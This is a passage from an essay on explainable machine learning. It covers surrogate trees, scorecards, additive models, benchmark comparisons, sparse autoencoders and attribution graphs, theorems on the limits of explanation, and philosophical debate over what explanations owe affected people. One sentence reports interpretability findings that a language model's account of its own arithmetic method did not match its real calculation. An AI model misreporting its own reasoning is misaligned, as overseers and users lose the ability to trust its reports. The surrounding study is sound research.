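| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees were somewhat less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees grown directly from the data. On the heart disease data, a standard tree-growing program was only 71.0% accurate.

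A promoter is a stretch of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. On the promoter task, the tree oddly gave the correct answer more often than it gave the network's answer. The two disagreed in about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree's questions explain an answer that the network did not give.

Even a tree that matched all of the model's predictions might not be faithful to it, since two programs can produce the same output in different ways. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal record, but not race. Race is correlated with both, so an imitation might reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A defendant who read that would have good reason to be outraged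 that the model used race, when it actually used age and criminal record.

A layperson can follow a path through a small tree if they understand its questions. TREPAN's trees had 9 to 12 questions on average, though some had the form "are at least two of these three things true?", which takes more effort. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted questions and conditions instead of testing readers. Their networks were also tiny, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. They warn that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) uses decision trees of different sizes to argue that a large tree can be completely open to inspection and still not give its reader any understanding.

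### Scorecards and additive models

An interpretable model needs no imitation, because people can read the model itself. Doctors have used one kind, the points-based scorecard, for decades. Rudin reproduces a scorecard that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of leaving prison. A person gets one point for at least two prior arrests and another if the number is higher still, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 on release. Anyone aged 40 or over loses a point. The total gives the risk:

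| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These risks follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1%. The same person at 25 would score 1, for a risk of 50%. People without training in statistics can check this calculation or object to it.

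The scorecard looks handmade, but a computer chose the questions and the points. It searched for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that minimise

prediction error + λ × number of questions

The second term penalizes complexity, as Ω does in LIME, but here the short formula makes the actual predictions. Requiring whole numbers makes the search much harder than ordinary training. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand.

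An *additive model* gives up less flexibility. It replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The reader can see what a feature does by looking at its curve. If a model scores two to four years in a job higher than five or more, as in the example from Barocas and colleagues, the curve would rise and then fall, which a single weight cannot represent. Many additive models also include a few terms for pairs of features. Such a model could reproduce the refused loan's score exactly by starting at 50 and subtracting 10 for low income, 6 for high debt and 14 for the combination, which leaves 20. SHAP had to divide those 14 points between income and debt, but this model shows them as a separate term.

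Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds that popular programs produce these curves and contour plots with so many sharp local fluctuations that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only smooth hills and valleys, each over two features. Three of them are enough to model survival on the Titanic, and one shows that upper-class women were more likely to survive. An engineer could probably understand that plot at a glance, but a member of the public would still need someone to explain what a contour plot is and why the heights are added together.

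### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that institutions should stop using black-box models with separate explanations for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a reader cannot tell which cases those are and has reason to distrust it in every case.

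This objection works well against whole-model imitations such as TREPAN's trees, but it is weaker against a counterfactual, which states one fact about the model without claiming to reproduce it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. A judge often knows something that is not in the data, such as how serious the current offence was, and the smallest change that would reverse a prediction doesn't show the judge how much weight to give that knowledge.

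Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks enter 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin sets it against a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
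- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-wrote, tested lists like this one on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The lists correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years in 66.5% of cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when medium and high scores were counted as predictions of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Both were poor predictors, since always predicting "no" would have been right for the 54% of people who faced no new charge.

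Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, so they were not obviously fairer. But anyone can see which rules produce that result and argue about whether a court should use them.

COMPAS is an awkward example for an argument about complexity. Rudin notes that the company did not use standard machine learning to create it and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if the company published it. In Burrell's terms, its opacity comes from secrecy. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret tool with 130 inputs, but it doesn't show that a simple model can replace a complex one.

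Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were also as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, submitted an additive model instead. She reports that it won a prize and that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the data.

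Rudin also has a theory about why this should happen often. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it about equally well. The larger that set of models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one, though it may not. She therefore proposes that the law forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under her weaker proposal, anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

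#### Replies to Rudin

Some researchers reject the idea that an explanation has to match the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that we rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from the process behind their judgments. It cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system also highlighted the regions of the X-ray that had influenced its output. Rudin objects that such highlights show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. In her example, the highlights for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are almost identical. Both points can be right, because a radiologist can examine the highlighted region and form an independent opinion, while a patient can't.

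Others object that using only interpretable models rules out too much. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, prefer interpretable models where they are equally accurate but call the restriction "often a severe limitation". It is most severe for images and text. A scorecard needs features that are meaningful on their own, which single pixels are not, and it cannot translate a letter or answer a question in prose.

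Rudin accepts that deep learning made major gains on images, and proposes neural networks with a final step that people can understand. One such network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images and adding up the similarities. For example, it might compare the bird's head with a typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A layperson can follow "this head looks like that head", but the layers that calculate the similarity are as hard to interpret as those in any other neural network.

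A model's form alone does not make it interpretable, since a weighted sum can be as long as Burrell's spam filter. According to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), interpretability in linear models often means having few nonzero weights. Angelino and colleagues describe a case from New York's stop-and-frisk policy. Goel and colleagues fitted a regression with 7,705 variables to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then reduced it to 98 variables and finally to three. The final version gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, and one for sights and sounds of criminal activity. All three versions are weighted sums, but a police officer could use only the last.

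### What readability costs in accuracy

Simpler models clearly lose accuracy on images and text. For tables of named features, such as loan applications, recent results are more mixed. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared additive models with black boxes, and other researchers have cited the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is an additive model that builds its curves out of many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a widely used black box.

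A larger test is now available. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and set up a public leaderboard that others can add to. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess: a lead of 400 points means that a model should do better on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the standings of 99 entries in November 2026, including these:

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best model's error was |
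|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (ranked first) | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost (many trees added together) | 1,389 | 17% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23% |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% |

All entries except the top one use tuned settings. To get the last column, researchers find the best model on each dataset, calculate how many per cent lower its error was, and average these percentages across the datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

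The claim about random forests is still true, since the EBM ranks above them. The claim about XGBoost is true only for default settings, where the two ratings are 1,209 and 1,191. Tuning raises XGBoost to 1,336 but the EBM only to 1,220. The EBM should lose to the top model on nearly every dataset. Rudin wrote in 2018 that complex models often have no significant advantage on this kind of data. That is no longer true on average, mainly because the best complex models have improved so much.

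But Elo scores reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. If the EBM has an error of 10% on some dataset, an error 21% lower would be 7.9%. A hospital might consider that difference decisive, while a lender might accept the higher error to get a model it can read and correct. Rudin faced the same choice when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results led to much larger gains because it helped the team find mistakes in the data.

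The accuracy lost by using a simpler model also varies a great deal from one dataset to another. In Koike's tests, a linear model predicted diabetes almost as well as an additive model that included pairs of features (0.825 against 0.831, where 1 is perfect). On bike rentals, the typical error was 142 for the linear model, 100 for an additive model without pairs and 49 for one with pairs. Rentals depend heavily on combinations of features, and these combinations also make a model hard to describe.

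It is hard to know in advance which readable model to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually predicted quantities best. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, the methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not indicate which would perform best, so a lender would have to try several. The study measured interpretability through proxies such as the size of a tree, so its results do not show which of these models people understand.

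### Sparse autoencoders: finding readable parts in a neural network

Since no readable model can replace a large language model, researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the network itself calculates. When the network processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit. Single units are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit might be active for Texas and recipes, and another for Texas and tennis. Neither alone would identify the subject, but activity in both would suggest Texas.

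A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller program that learns to find such combinations. It turns the activity a into a list f of new numbers and then tries to rebuild the activity from them:

f = max(0, Wa + c)

â = Vf + d

Here W and V are tables of weights, c and d are constants, and â is the rebuilt activity. Training looks for the values that minimise

|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many of the new numbers at once, so most of them are zero for any given word. Researchers call each entry of f a feature, but I call it an *internal feature* to distinguish it from a model's inputs. To name one, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of these passages are about Texas, they label it "Texas". The label is a person's judgment and can be too broad or too narrow.

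*XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data interpretable. On seven datasets, its accuracy score, which ranges from 0 to 1, stayed within 0.01 of an ordinary network's. It scored lower than XGBoost on six of the seven, by up to 0.064.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, but not how the network computes the activity at the next point. A *transcoder* imitates that computation. It takes the input to a block of the network and predicts the block's output, also using a small number of active internal features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders whose features can contribute to every later layer. They replaced the network's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each word position separately, with these transcoders and called the result a replacement model. Like TREPAN's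 tree, it is a surrogate model, but it imitates the network's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

An *attribution graph* shows how internal features lead to the answer to a single prompt. Researchers run the prompt through the original model and record its activity. They then fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on earlier words, and add correction terms wherever the replacement model's calculation differs from the original's. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. The researchers calculate these effects, discard the weak ones, group similar features and draw the result as a diagram.

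Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, where they worked. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, which a memorised connection between the two cities would not need. Internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin.

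A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, because the replacement model might reach the answer in a different way from the original. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activity. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been a by-product, replacing them would not have produced the capital of California. This is much stronger evidence than the agreement figures for TREPAN, because two models can give the same answers but reach them in very different ways.

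These successes were selected, however. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement model without its correction terms chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The correction terms make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them. Because the method holds the attention pattern fixed, the graph also does not show why the model attended to some words and not others, which is the interesting part for some prompts.

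### Who can read an attribution graph

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a specialist needed a few hours to understand the attribution graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* introduces newcomers to the concepts they need before reading the research itself, including superposition (the overlap that makes single units hard to read), sparse autoencoders, replacement models and attribution graphs. It also describes the current view inside Claude as partial.

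The Dallas result is easy to explain in ordinary language. The model worked out the state first, and when researchers changed the state to California, it named California's capital. That explanation is faithful as far as it goes, but it needs the qualification about the shortcut, and readers can easily read too much into it. A blog review of the paper reports that following the steps from Dallas to Austin "felt like watching it reason". People wrote the labels on the graph, and those labels contribute a lot to that feeling.

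General findings reach a wider audience. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, passed on to his blog's readers the finding that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits. Readers can learn something about language models from this, but not why a model gave one of them a particular answer. To explain that answer, someone would have to trace the reader's own prompt, which could easily be among the three-quarters that yield no satisfying account. The tracing would have to take little enough work to do on request. Researchers would also have to test the link behind each sentence of the explanation by changing the model's activity, and the reader would need to know how much the graph left out.

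Even then, the explanation might answer the wrong question. Besold and Uckelman give the example of asking why a certain car is red. In a physics class, a good answer is that it reflects light of 625 to 740 nanometres, but someone who knows that the owner prefers other colours wants to hear that the dealer had only red cars left. An attribution graph is like the physics answer. Someone who was refused a loan on a language model's advice would usually learn more from a counterfactual.

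The graph could still help them indirectly, because an auditor could use it to check whether the lender's stated reason matches what the model calculated. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of check on simple addition and found that a model's account of its method did not match its calculation.

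## Arguments and proofs about simple explanations of complex models

None of the methods so far gives a short and complete account of a complex model. Better methods might, or it might be impossible. Mathematicians can prove part of the answer to whether it is possible, and philosophers and social scientists have asked how much it matters. Both questions depend on who wants the explanation and why.

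### What different people need to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009, with scientific computer simulations in mind. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes these to be the facts about a system that the person could use to explain its output. Like Burrell's, this definition makes opacity depend on the person, and it also allows opacity to change as the person learns. Humphreys called a system essentially opaque to someone who could never in practice know all the relevant elements, given limited time, money and computing power. Better methods could therefore make some of these systems less opaque.

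Which elements are relevant depends on the person's role. Zednik takes four questions from David Marr, a scientist who studied vision, and matches them to the people around a loan-scoring system:

| Question | Who mainly asks it | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The teller | Which entries go in, and what comes out? |
| Why does it do that? | The employee who decides, examiners, the applicant, past applicants whose data trained the model | Which facts about a person make them a risk? |
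| How does it do it? | Software developers | Which internal steps lead to the score? |
| Where does it happen? | Hardware engineers, sometimes examiners and applicants | Which machine, in which country, holds the data? |

Answering a what-question requires only a description of a model's inputs and outputs, while answering a why-question also requires saying what they correspond to in the world. Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks were photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. Someone who asked only what the network did would not have noticed the problem.

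In Zednik's scheme, an applicant needs to learn only that, for instance, a low income can lead to a refusal. Looking inside the model to see how it represents income is a matter for developers. One of his own examples suggests that this division is too simple. He imagines a network that combines an applicant's data into something like the category "foolhardy" and assigns it to someone who was once the victim of a Ponzi scheme. Both the developers and the applicant would want to know about this category, since the applicant could object that being defrauded is not the same as being reckless.

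### Rules that are clear but make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often conflate. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous and interdependent for a person to understand. It is *nonintuitive* if a person can understand the rules but not why they would make sense.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who fills in the application form in capital letters, because such people repaid less often in its records. This model is so simple that an applicant can predict exactly what it will do, and a one-sentence explanation can be both faithful and easy to understand. But the applicant still won't know what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan.

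XAI methods mainly address inscrutability, but Selbst and Barocas argue that people also hope to judge a decision by intuition once they can see its basis. Intuition is a poor guide to statistical patterns like the one involving capital letters, which could be a real discovery or an accident of the lender's data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model and why they made their choices. The lender would have to show how strong the pattern was and defend its decision to use it, and no analysis of the finished model could supply that defence.

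### Why a much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies inscrutability mathematically. He treats an explanation as a second model, g, that people can read and that imitates the original model, f. TREPAN's decision trees are explanations of this kind. He compares f and g by their *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits (zeros or ones) of the shortest computer program that produces the same output as f for every input.

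Rao's complexity gap theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the programming language. For the proof, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem formalizes Rudin's argument that a completely accurate explanation would be the model itself. Other impossibility theorems concern feature scores, but this one covers any simpler model offered as an explanation.

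Suppose a lender's model uses ten yes/no features, such as whether an applicant owns a home, which allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible applicants. A simple rule that gives the same verdict as the model for 973 of them has a fidelity of 95%, about as high as that of TREPAN's best trees. The rule differs from the model on the other 51, and Rudin objected that a reader of such an imitation cannot tell which ones those are.

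The lender knows, or could easily find out, whether the rule and the model agree on an applicant. It can run both and withhold the explanation if the results differ. That would catch all 51 errors, although matching results would not prove that the rule and the model produced them in the same way.

The lender could also correct the rule by listing its 51 unrelated exceptions. Each possible applicant corresponds to a string of ten zeros and ones, so the list takes 510 bits. The corrected rule would be completely accurate, but a reader would have to remember every exception as well as the original rule.

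#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show how large the error must be. One wrong verdict among 1,024 is enough to satisfy it. The 51 wrong verdicts might affect more or fewer than 5% of real applicants, because real applicants are not spread evenly over the possible combinations. The 51 might include combinations that never occur in practice, or one that describes a tenth of the bank's customers.

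It also doesn't show that large models are hard to explain. K(f) measures the complexity of the model's behaviour, however many weights the model has. A neural network with a million weights may have learned only to approve everyone who earns over £30,000, and one sentence would then explain its decisions perfectly. Nobody can generally tell in advance whether a network is this simple, because no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every model.

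Finally, a short program may not be simple for a human reader. Rao writes that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimum mental resources needed to understand a function, but he offers no evidence. Suppose a lender numbers the possible applicants from 0 to 1,023, squares each number, and approves those whose square has an odd digit in the hundreds place. The program takes one line, but a reader can't tell from it what sort of person gets a loan. A program that lists a hundred eligible occupations is much longer but much easier to use. Rao names measures that better match human thinking as a task for future research.

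### Random models and single cases

Rao does prove that large errors are unavoidable for one kind of model, a random one. If a coin toss decides the verdict for each of the 1,024 possible applicants, then with very high probability every sufficiently short explanation will be wrong about at least a quarter of them. There are far fewer short programs than possible sets of verdicts, so it is extremely unlikely that any of these programs will match the coin tosses well.

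Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the complete list of verdicts, but this claim is too strong. An explanation could record the verdicts for three-quarters of the applicants and give the rest whichever verdict is more common among them. It would be wrong about at most an eighth of all applicants. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full list, which for ten features is roughly 173 bits out of 1,024.

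Trained models are not random functions. A model can make useful predictions about new people only if its training data contains regularities, and those regularities make a short description possible. Rao suggests that complex systems may still behave like random functions in some regions of their input space, but he does not test any such regions.

Rao also considers models whose output changes gradually, which are more realistic. For these, one can divide each feature's range into steps and record one answer for each combination. With ten steps per feature, two features need 100 answers and ten features need 10 billion. Rao concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features.

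This shows only that his recipe becomes very long. Many gradual models have much shorter explanations. For example, a weighted sum of ten features takes eleven numbers, counting the constant. Rao also states a minimum length for every gradual model, but a model that gives everyone the same score is a counterexample, because it is gradual and can be described in a few words. At most, the minimum applies to the hardest models of this kind. Rao is more optimistic about data whose features vary together. If a thousand features behave roughly like ten, the length of the explanation depends on the ten.

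#### Explaining one neighbourhood

Rao argues that an explanation of one decision can be far shorter than an explanation of the whole model, because it has to cover only similar cases. To illustrate with a single feature, suppose a score changes by at most 2 points for each £1,000 of income, and the reader can accept an error of 5 points. If an applicant scores 20, then everyone who is otherwise identical and has an income within £2,500 of theirs scores between 15 and 25. The sentence "People very like you score about 20" is therefore accurate enough for all of them.

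Rao's definition only requires a short function that stays close to the model, and a constant meets that requirement. But a constant is useless as an explanation because it contains no reason. LIME at least shows which features raise or lower the score.

For wider neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into many small regions and gives each one a single answer. He counts the bits needed to describe this procedure but not the bits needed to store the answers, and the number of answers again grows exponentially with the number of features. His result therefore holds only very close to the case being explained, like the straight lines that Wachter and colleagues fitted to their wavy curve.

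### Does the proof rule out explanation laws?

Rao argues that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit how complex models may be, accept errors in the explanations, or give up on human understanding.

The proof doesn't support this for most meanings of "negligible". It uses the explanation's largest error on any input. A yes/no verdict is either right or wrong, so the largest error is the same whether the explanation is wrong about one possible applicant or all 1,024. The conclusion is even weaker for numerical scores. If a model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the proof allows an explanation that is never off by more than one point. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but his bound doesn't depend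 on the size of the gap.

He has shown that once a model is complex enough, a law could not require explanations that are both readable and exactly right about every possible input. He suspects that some existing rules come close to requiring this, including the EU AI Act's requirement of "sufficient transparency". But "sufficient" allows some error, and an explanation of one decision need not imitate the model at all.

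Rao's practical proposals are more useful than the impossibility claim. He suggests a rule should state the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it must cover, its maximum length and the acceptable error. An auditor checking a lender for discrimination needs an explanation that covers many applicants, while an applicant mainly needs one that covers their own case.

### What an explanation can teach someone with no background knowledge

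A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a reader might want to know. For a loan, these are whether the applicant would repay, what the model predicts, and whether the model is wrong. They then ask what an explanation can add for someone with no intuitions about the task. By intuitions they mean any relevant knowledge or belief, such as that people with large debts tend to struggle with repayments.

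In the first theorem, the reader has not seen the model's prediction. An explanation derived from the model can help the reader guess the prediction, because the explanation carries information about the model.

The second theorem covers readers who have already seen the prediction. An explanation derived only from the model cannot help them judge better whether the applicant would repay or whether the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that the explanation contains no information about the world beyond what the model has, and they assume that the model already makes the best prediction it can. A reader without relevant knowledge can therefore do no better than follow the model.

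In one example, an alien has to sort articles by topic but understands no human language. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can show the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

The second theorem may be slightly too strong. If the pass mark is 45, a reader who knows nothing about lending could still reasonably trust a refusal at 44 points less than one at 20. An explanation that showed the score would help the reader guess where the model is wrong, even though the explanation came entirely from the model. The proof leaves this out because it covers only the verdict.

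The same explanation can be very useful to a reader with the right knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe two ways such a reader might notice a mistake, by seeing that the model used something irrelevant or that it used something relevant in the wrong direction. Developers who use LIME to find a fault rely on this, since they already know what the right answer looks like.

Explanations can also give people new intuitions, but this is harder. In one model that detects fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is important. The fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to mention fewer specific places, such as a street or neighbourhood. Most readers who learn only that "Chicago" matters would dismiss that as an error. They are in the same position as the applicant who wrote in capital letters.

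#### An experiment with hidden labels

Chen and colleagues also asked 242 people in an experiment to say whether someone earned more or less than $50,000. Each profile gave the person's age and education, a prediction, and a highlighted feature that supposedly explained the prediction. The researchers made up the predictions and explanations so that they could control them. One group saw the features' real names, and the other saw only "feature A" and "feature B".

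People who saw the real names agreed with the predictions 54% of the time, compared with 71% for people who didn't. This is consistent with people deferring to the machine when they have little information.

Another comparison involved 70 people in the first group who believed that income rises with education and age, and that education matters more. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation fitted these beliefs, and with 84% of the same predictions when the explanation clashed with them. A plausible explanation therefore made people somewhat more willing to accept the same predictions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test their theorems directly. It measured agreement with invented predictions, not whether anyone made better decisions.

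### Someone contesting one decision

The theorems are least restrictive for a person who wants to challenge a single decision. Suppose another applicant at the bank in the earlier loan example has a typical income, but the bank's file shows a high debt, so the model's score is 44 and the bank refuses the loan. The file is out of date because the applicant repaid the debt last year. With the correct figure, the score would be 50 and the bank would approve the loan.

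The counterfactual "You would have got the loan if your debt had been at the typical level" is short and exactly true. Rao's theorem does not apply to it because a counterfactual is not meant to imitate the model. It is useful because, as Chen and colleagues argue, the applicant knows something that is not in the model. An applicant whose file was correct would learn just as much about the model from it, but would gain no grounds for an appeal.

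Several authors have argued that less exact explanations can still be valuable, or that explanations should be about something other than the individual decision. This applicant's case is a useful test of their proposals.

#### Explanations as idealised models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to critics who regard methods such as LIME as mere rationalisation. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who say these methods produce "ersatz understanding". The critics point out that the surrogate model calculates something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent real understanding.

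He argues that scientists also learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and quantity. It treats the molecules as if they never interacted, although they do. A more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simple one still gain some understanding of gases. Similarly, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population of bats reproducing asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

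Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations* and describes three ways they help. They make a model simple enough to understand, and they can also show that a factor makes no real difference or remove distracting influences so that one pattern stands out. He finds all three in LIME. For instance, when LIME greys out most of a photograph, the viewer learns that those parts hardly affected the model's answer.

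The comparison is a good reply to the claim that no simplified explanation could produce understanding. But physicists know roughly when the gas law holds, and a student can look this up, whereas a loan applicant usually has no idea how far to trust a LIME explanation. A simplified explanation can also be false about something that matters. In the earlier loan example, the one-feature version of LIME kept income and left out debt. On Fleisher's account, leaving debt out should indicate that it is unimportant, yet a typical debt would have raised that applicant's score by 20 points.

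Fleisher grants that methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that many current explanations may not be well supported. He says Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter also noticed the resemblance to scientific models in 2019, but took it as a reason to doubt most of these methods and prefer counterfactuals.

Fleisher's standard is strict for the applicant with the outdated file. He writes that if a bank attributes a refusal to low income, income must have driven the decision, or the bank has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. So he would allow the bank to leave out most of the calculation, but not to leave out the debt and name something else. Idealisation is easier to defend when a developer or auditor wants a general picture of a model and can check where that picture is inaccurate.

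#### Explanation as communication

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, argues that an explanation doesn't have to reveal how a system works. A sociologist, she builds on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which people never share their actual thoughts and each person interprets what others communicate in their own way. When someone asks us why we did something, we give a reason suited to the person and the occasion, and nobody expects us to describe what our neurons did. Esposito thinks it is a double standard to demand more from machines.

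She holds that an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. The information in it usually differs from what the machine used. On this view, no one has to choose between an accurate model and an explainable one, because the explanation comes afterwards and doesn't change the model. The approach also suits people with different levels of knowledge, who can ask different questions and get different answers.

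But the applicant's case shows that an explanation can meet Esposito's criterion and still lead someone to argue about the wrong thing. Suppose the bank's chatbot replies that the loan was rather large for someone on their income. The applicant understands this and objects, with payslips to prove that the income is sufficient. This exchange satisfies the criterion, but the model will still give a score of 44 because the debt is still in the file.

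People also give reasons that are not the real ones, as Esposito says, but a loan officer who gives a reason usually has to stand by it. If the applicant disproves it, the officer has to reconsider or find another reason, and a manager can question the officer. A bank could accept the same obligation for its automated explanations, as in Wachter and colleagues' idea of a contract to honour a counterfactual. Even an unfaithful explanation would then give the applicant some power, although the bank would in effect be deciding by the stated reason instead of its model.

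Esposito writes that users may make sense of what a machine communicates and still use it badly, and she treats this as a separate problem from explainability. The two problems are hard to separate for someone contesting a refusal.

#### Justifying the whole system

Another objection is that individual explanations are at the wrong level. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk focuses on governments and asks what explanations enable citizens to do. One of her examples is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025, which used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students did not receive the evidence against them. Pamuk asks whether disclosing the phrases that the tool weighs heavily would be enough.

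She thinks the public needs a *system-level justification*, which would defend the system as a whole by standards citizens have settled politically, in terms the public can understand. It would address how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and who is responsible for that distribution. This could matter to an individual applicant in the example of the capital-letters lender, who may know exactly why the lender refused them and have no factual error to correct, but object to the rule itself.

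Pamuk is also sceptical of counterfactual explanations. They give people more power to get what they want, but she argues that they also give the state more power over people. She imagines a child protection algorithm that lists the changes parents must make to keep their child, such as arriving on time for appointments or even moving house. Parents would have little choice but to comply and no way of judging whether the advice made sense. The advice would also imply that they were at fault rather than the system.

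Her criticism is strongest when the explanation serves as advice. The applicant with the outdated file only has to show that a record is wrong, not live differently. A justification of the whole system would help little with that. The bank could give excellent reasons for counting debt, publish its error rates and name the responsible manager, and the applicant would still not know that the repaid debt was the problem. A system can be justified overall and still be wrong about one person. A true explanation of every refusal would not show whether the system was fair either, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

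Pamuk does not think that disclosing technical details would solve the problem either. She argues that disclosure mostly empowers experts from private companies, who can interpret the details for everyone else or obscure them. Here, opacity from technical illiteracy also has political consequences.

#### Explanation in place of disclosure

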